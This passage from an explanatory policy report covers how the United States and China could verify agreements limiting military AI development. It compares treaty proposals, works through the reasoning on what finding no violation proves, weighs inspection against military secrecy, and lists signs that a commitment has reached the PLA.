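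This hasn't been tried at nearly the necessary scale. Baker and colleagues expect that determined operators could get around such devices until researchers make substantial progress. Chinese officers would also suspect an American chip with a reporting function of being used to spy on them, and Americans would suspect a Huawei chip of sending false reports. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so they prefer simpler devices that both countries can take apart and inspect.

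These methods also cover only equipment that outsiders know about. A hidden cluster of older chips would keep no records for anyone.

### What the main proposals do about secret sites

Several groups have combined these methods into plans since 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has produced two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists many possible mechanisms. The later *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty. The table compares how these and the other plans treat the military.

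| Plan | Main idea | Military and secret sites |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Ten methods, grouped by how much cooperation they need | Five methods work without the suspect's consent, but the suspect could build underground or inside a power plant |
| Scher and Thiergart | A menu of mechanisms for different policy goals | Keep AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, so that inspectors see fewer secrets |
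| Harack and colleagues | A neutral data center checks secret records | Assume that armies and spies use AI, and study container-sized data centers that could move to undisclosed places |
| Baker and colleagues | Six fairly independent layers of checks | Could check some military limits, but only for work on thousands of chips |
| Scher and colleagues | Put AI chips into monitored facilities | Adjust the checks to a site's sensitivity, and switch off chips that nobody can verify |

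The draft treaty goes furthest, providing for continuous checks at declared sites with no general exemption for armies in those provisions. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and start monitoring at 16 H100 chips. One PLA laboratory happened to request exactly 16 H100s in May 2025. But a container with six times as many chips looks ordinary from outside, so foreigners would have almost no chance of finding that laboratory without help from inside China.

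Two other plans in the same comparison ban only training runs above 10²⁷ operations. A limit that high is much easier to check, because a violator would need a large site or a lot of time. It would also leave the PLA free to do nearly everything it is known to do with AI today.

Limits on research methods would be harder to check than limits on computing, because a better algorithm can fit on a memory stick. *Additional research for Plan A*, a supplement to a proposal for slowing AI development, acknowledges that a version of the plan that mainly limited computing instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce.

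MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that governments need to know where the chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting models can do. For civilian companies, all three seem achievable with enough money and goodwill. For the PLA, outsiders could learn only the rough location of chips at big sites.

Many plans for verifying AI commitments borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the agency's methods one by one. The precedent is weaker for armies, because in the five officially recognized nuclear powers, including China, the agency inspects only civilian facilities that the government has offered, and it has no access to the PLA's warheads. An AI agency built on the same terms could monitor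 Alibaba closely without ever entering a PLA laboratory.

### What silence is worth

If the United States had a cap agreement with China and found no violation for a year, how reassured should it be? The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose American officials initially see a 30 percent chance that the PLA is running a forbidden program, and their methods have a 60 percent chance of finding one if it exists. In 100 such situations, 30 would involve a breach, and the Americans would detect 18 of these and miss 12. In the other 70, there would be nothing to find. They would find nothing in 82 cases, and a breach would exist in 12 of those, or about 15 percent.

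After a year with no sign of a violation, outsiders have halved their estimate of the chance that the other side is cheating, to one in seven. That may still be too high for a general who is obeying the same cap.

How much officials can learn from finding no evidence of a violation depends heavily on the commitment. If they initially put the chance of a violation at 30 percent, finding nothing would lower that estimate to only about 26 percent for a commitment to human control in nuclear command, where the chance of detecting a violation might be 20 percent. For a commitment covering a very large training site, the chance of detection might be 95 percent, and finding nothing would lower the estimate to about 2 percent.

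Adding methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Two independent methods that each find 60 percent of breaches would together miss only 16 percent. If the chance of a breach was first estimated at 30 percent, finding nothing with either method would lower it to about 6 percent. This is why Baker and colleagues want six layers of verification. But if the PLA moves its chips underground and also restricts who knows about them, the same decision could defeat both satellites and informants. Finding nothing with both would then be hardly better evidence of compliance than finding nothing with one.

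If the methods also raised false alarms in 10 percent of the cases where China was complying, an alarm would mean about a 72 percent chance of a real breach. That would be enough to justify confronting Beijing, but probably not enough to justify ending a treaty.

### Why armies refuse inspectors

Inspectors could expose a company's commercial secrets, but what they learn about an army could also help an enemy defeat it. If foreigners checked the data that the PLA institute used to train its model on intercepted communications, they would learn which networks China can read. The US Air Force could use even a list of sites with chip counts to decide what to bomb first. The Pentagon would object to Chinese inspectors on the same grounds.

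Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some agreements. People who still want inspections have three main replies.

Under managed access, the host of a chemical weapons inspection can shield unrelated secrets by covering equipment, removing papers, logging off computers, and letting inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. This works when inspectors are looking for nerve agent, but at a data center they need to examine the computers themselves. Managed access could still let them count chips and read power meters behind a screen, which would be enough to verify a limit on a site's size but not a limit on what it may compute.

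Inspectors can sometimes answer one question with a measurement that reveals little else. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they distinguished the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring neutrons from each missile's warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The paper finds no comparable test for AI. A counter of computing operations comes closest, but it would show only how much training a model had received, not what the model would do in a war.

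Neutral inspectors from Switzerland or Singapore might alarm the PLA less than officials from the Pentagon, but it would reasonably assume that any foreigner could be working for the Americans. The sealed computer in a jointly built data center is meant to solve this problem by replacing human inspectors. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that such tools could make agreements credible without exposing anyone's secrets. That may be true for companies, but a general would have to risk his intercepted files on the claim that the other country's hackers couldn't get into the machine, and China and the United States probably have the world's best hackers.

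One system would have each country declare its large AI sites and let inspectors visit only those. It is the easiest system to accept, but also the easiest to evade, because the PLA can leave its own sites off the list. The list would still help. Without it, an unexplained data center on a Chinese army base breaks no rule, and the Americans would have to prove what it had computed. If the agreement required both countries to declare every site above 10 megawatts, an undeclared site of that size would itself be a violation, and a photograph might be enough to show it. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation.

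The last approach seems the most realistic for the PLA, which would have to reveal only that a site exists and roughly how big it is. The United States may already know this from satellites. Keeping AI data centers off sensitive bases, as Scher and Thiergart propose, would make an occasional visit easier for the PLA to accept. The approach would not help with weapons or nuclear command, because a breach there would not show up as a building.

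### Asking for less

Confidence-building measures avoid most of these problems because they don't try to prove compliance. A hotline or a notice about a military exercise doesn't require anyone to open a laboratory to inspectors. Washington and Moscow used them during the Cold War, and Lonergan thinks that history can offer some lessons for AI, though the rivalry and the technology are different now.

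In September 2024 the PLA fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, and Beijing told Washington beforehand. The notice reduced the chance that American officers would misread the launch. It was also easy to check, because a missile crossing the Pacific shows up on radar. If China gave notice of one large training run for a military AI model, the Americans could look at the site, but they would have no way of knowing about other runs China hadn't mentioned.

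The planned US-China incident channel has the same weakness, because silence could mean either that nothing has happened or that nobody has reported it. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well both governments protected sensitive information, which would matter even more if an incident involved military software. Sam Bresnick, who studied the PLA's tenders, expects even less at first. He thinks the most realistic goal is for each country to explain which AI risks worry it and what it can do about them at home.

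Unofficial talks can help prepare for official commitments, because scholars can try out ideas without committing an army to anything. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, American and Chinese participants discuss which military uses their governments should deal with first. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, in her 2025 contribution to the same exchange, accepted that the two countries have a special responsibility to keep military AI from harming civilians, but was acutely aware of how much their rivalry hinders real cooperation.

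A government that wants to avoid accidents should take confidence-building measures seriously, but it would need more than these measures before restraining its own military AI because China has promised to do the same.

### Signs that a promise had reached the PLA

Some evidence would show that a promise had at least entered the military system, even if nobody could inspect the result. The most useful signs are ones Beijing could not fake without giving something up.

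- **A declaration that names military sites.** This would be the strongest sign. If China listed a computer at the National University of Defense Technology, with its chip count and power supply, foreign analysts could compare the entry with satellite images. A false entry would be a risk. The PLA's Institute of Chemical Defence already appears in China's chemical declarations, so there is a precedent.
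- **A published CMC regulation on AI.** It should say which units it covers, what they may not do, and which department checks. A news item giving only the title and number of chapters, as Xinhua has done for weapons testing, would show much less. Even a full text proves only that an order exists.
- **New conditions in military contracts.** Tenders or inspection standards might start to require that an operator can halt a weapon, or that a supplier reports the operations used in training. Suppliers would have to spend money on this, and outsiders might see the wording.
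- **Officers in the talks.** Someone from the Joint Staff Department or the Equipment Development Department could explain what the PLA is able to carry out and take the text back to the people who write its orders. Attendance alone proves little, since the MSS was in the cyber dialogue after 2015 and its hackers carried on.
- **A report about the PLA's own mistake.** If China used the incident channel to admit that a military system had gone wrong, some officer must have had instructions to report it.
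- **A punishment.** An announcement that an officer lost his post for exceeding an AI limit would suggest that somebody was checking, though Party investigators sometimes choose charges for convenience.

A Defense Ministry spokesman repeating that people must control weapons would be a much weaker sign, because he has said so before and nobody had to change anything.

The absence of these signs wouldn't prove that the PLA had ignored a promise, because the CMC can keep its regulations secret. Beijing could still have an officer show his American counterparts the articles on scope and enforcement in a closed meeting, where the Americans could ask which units had received them.
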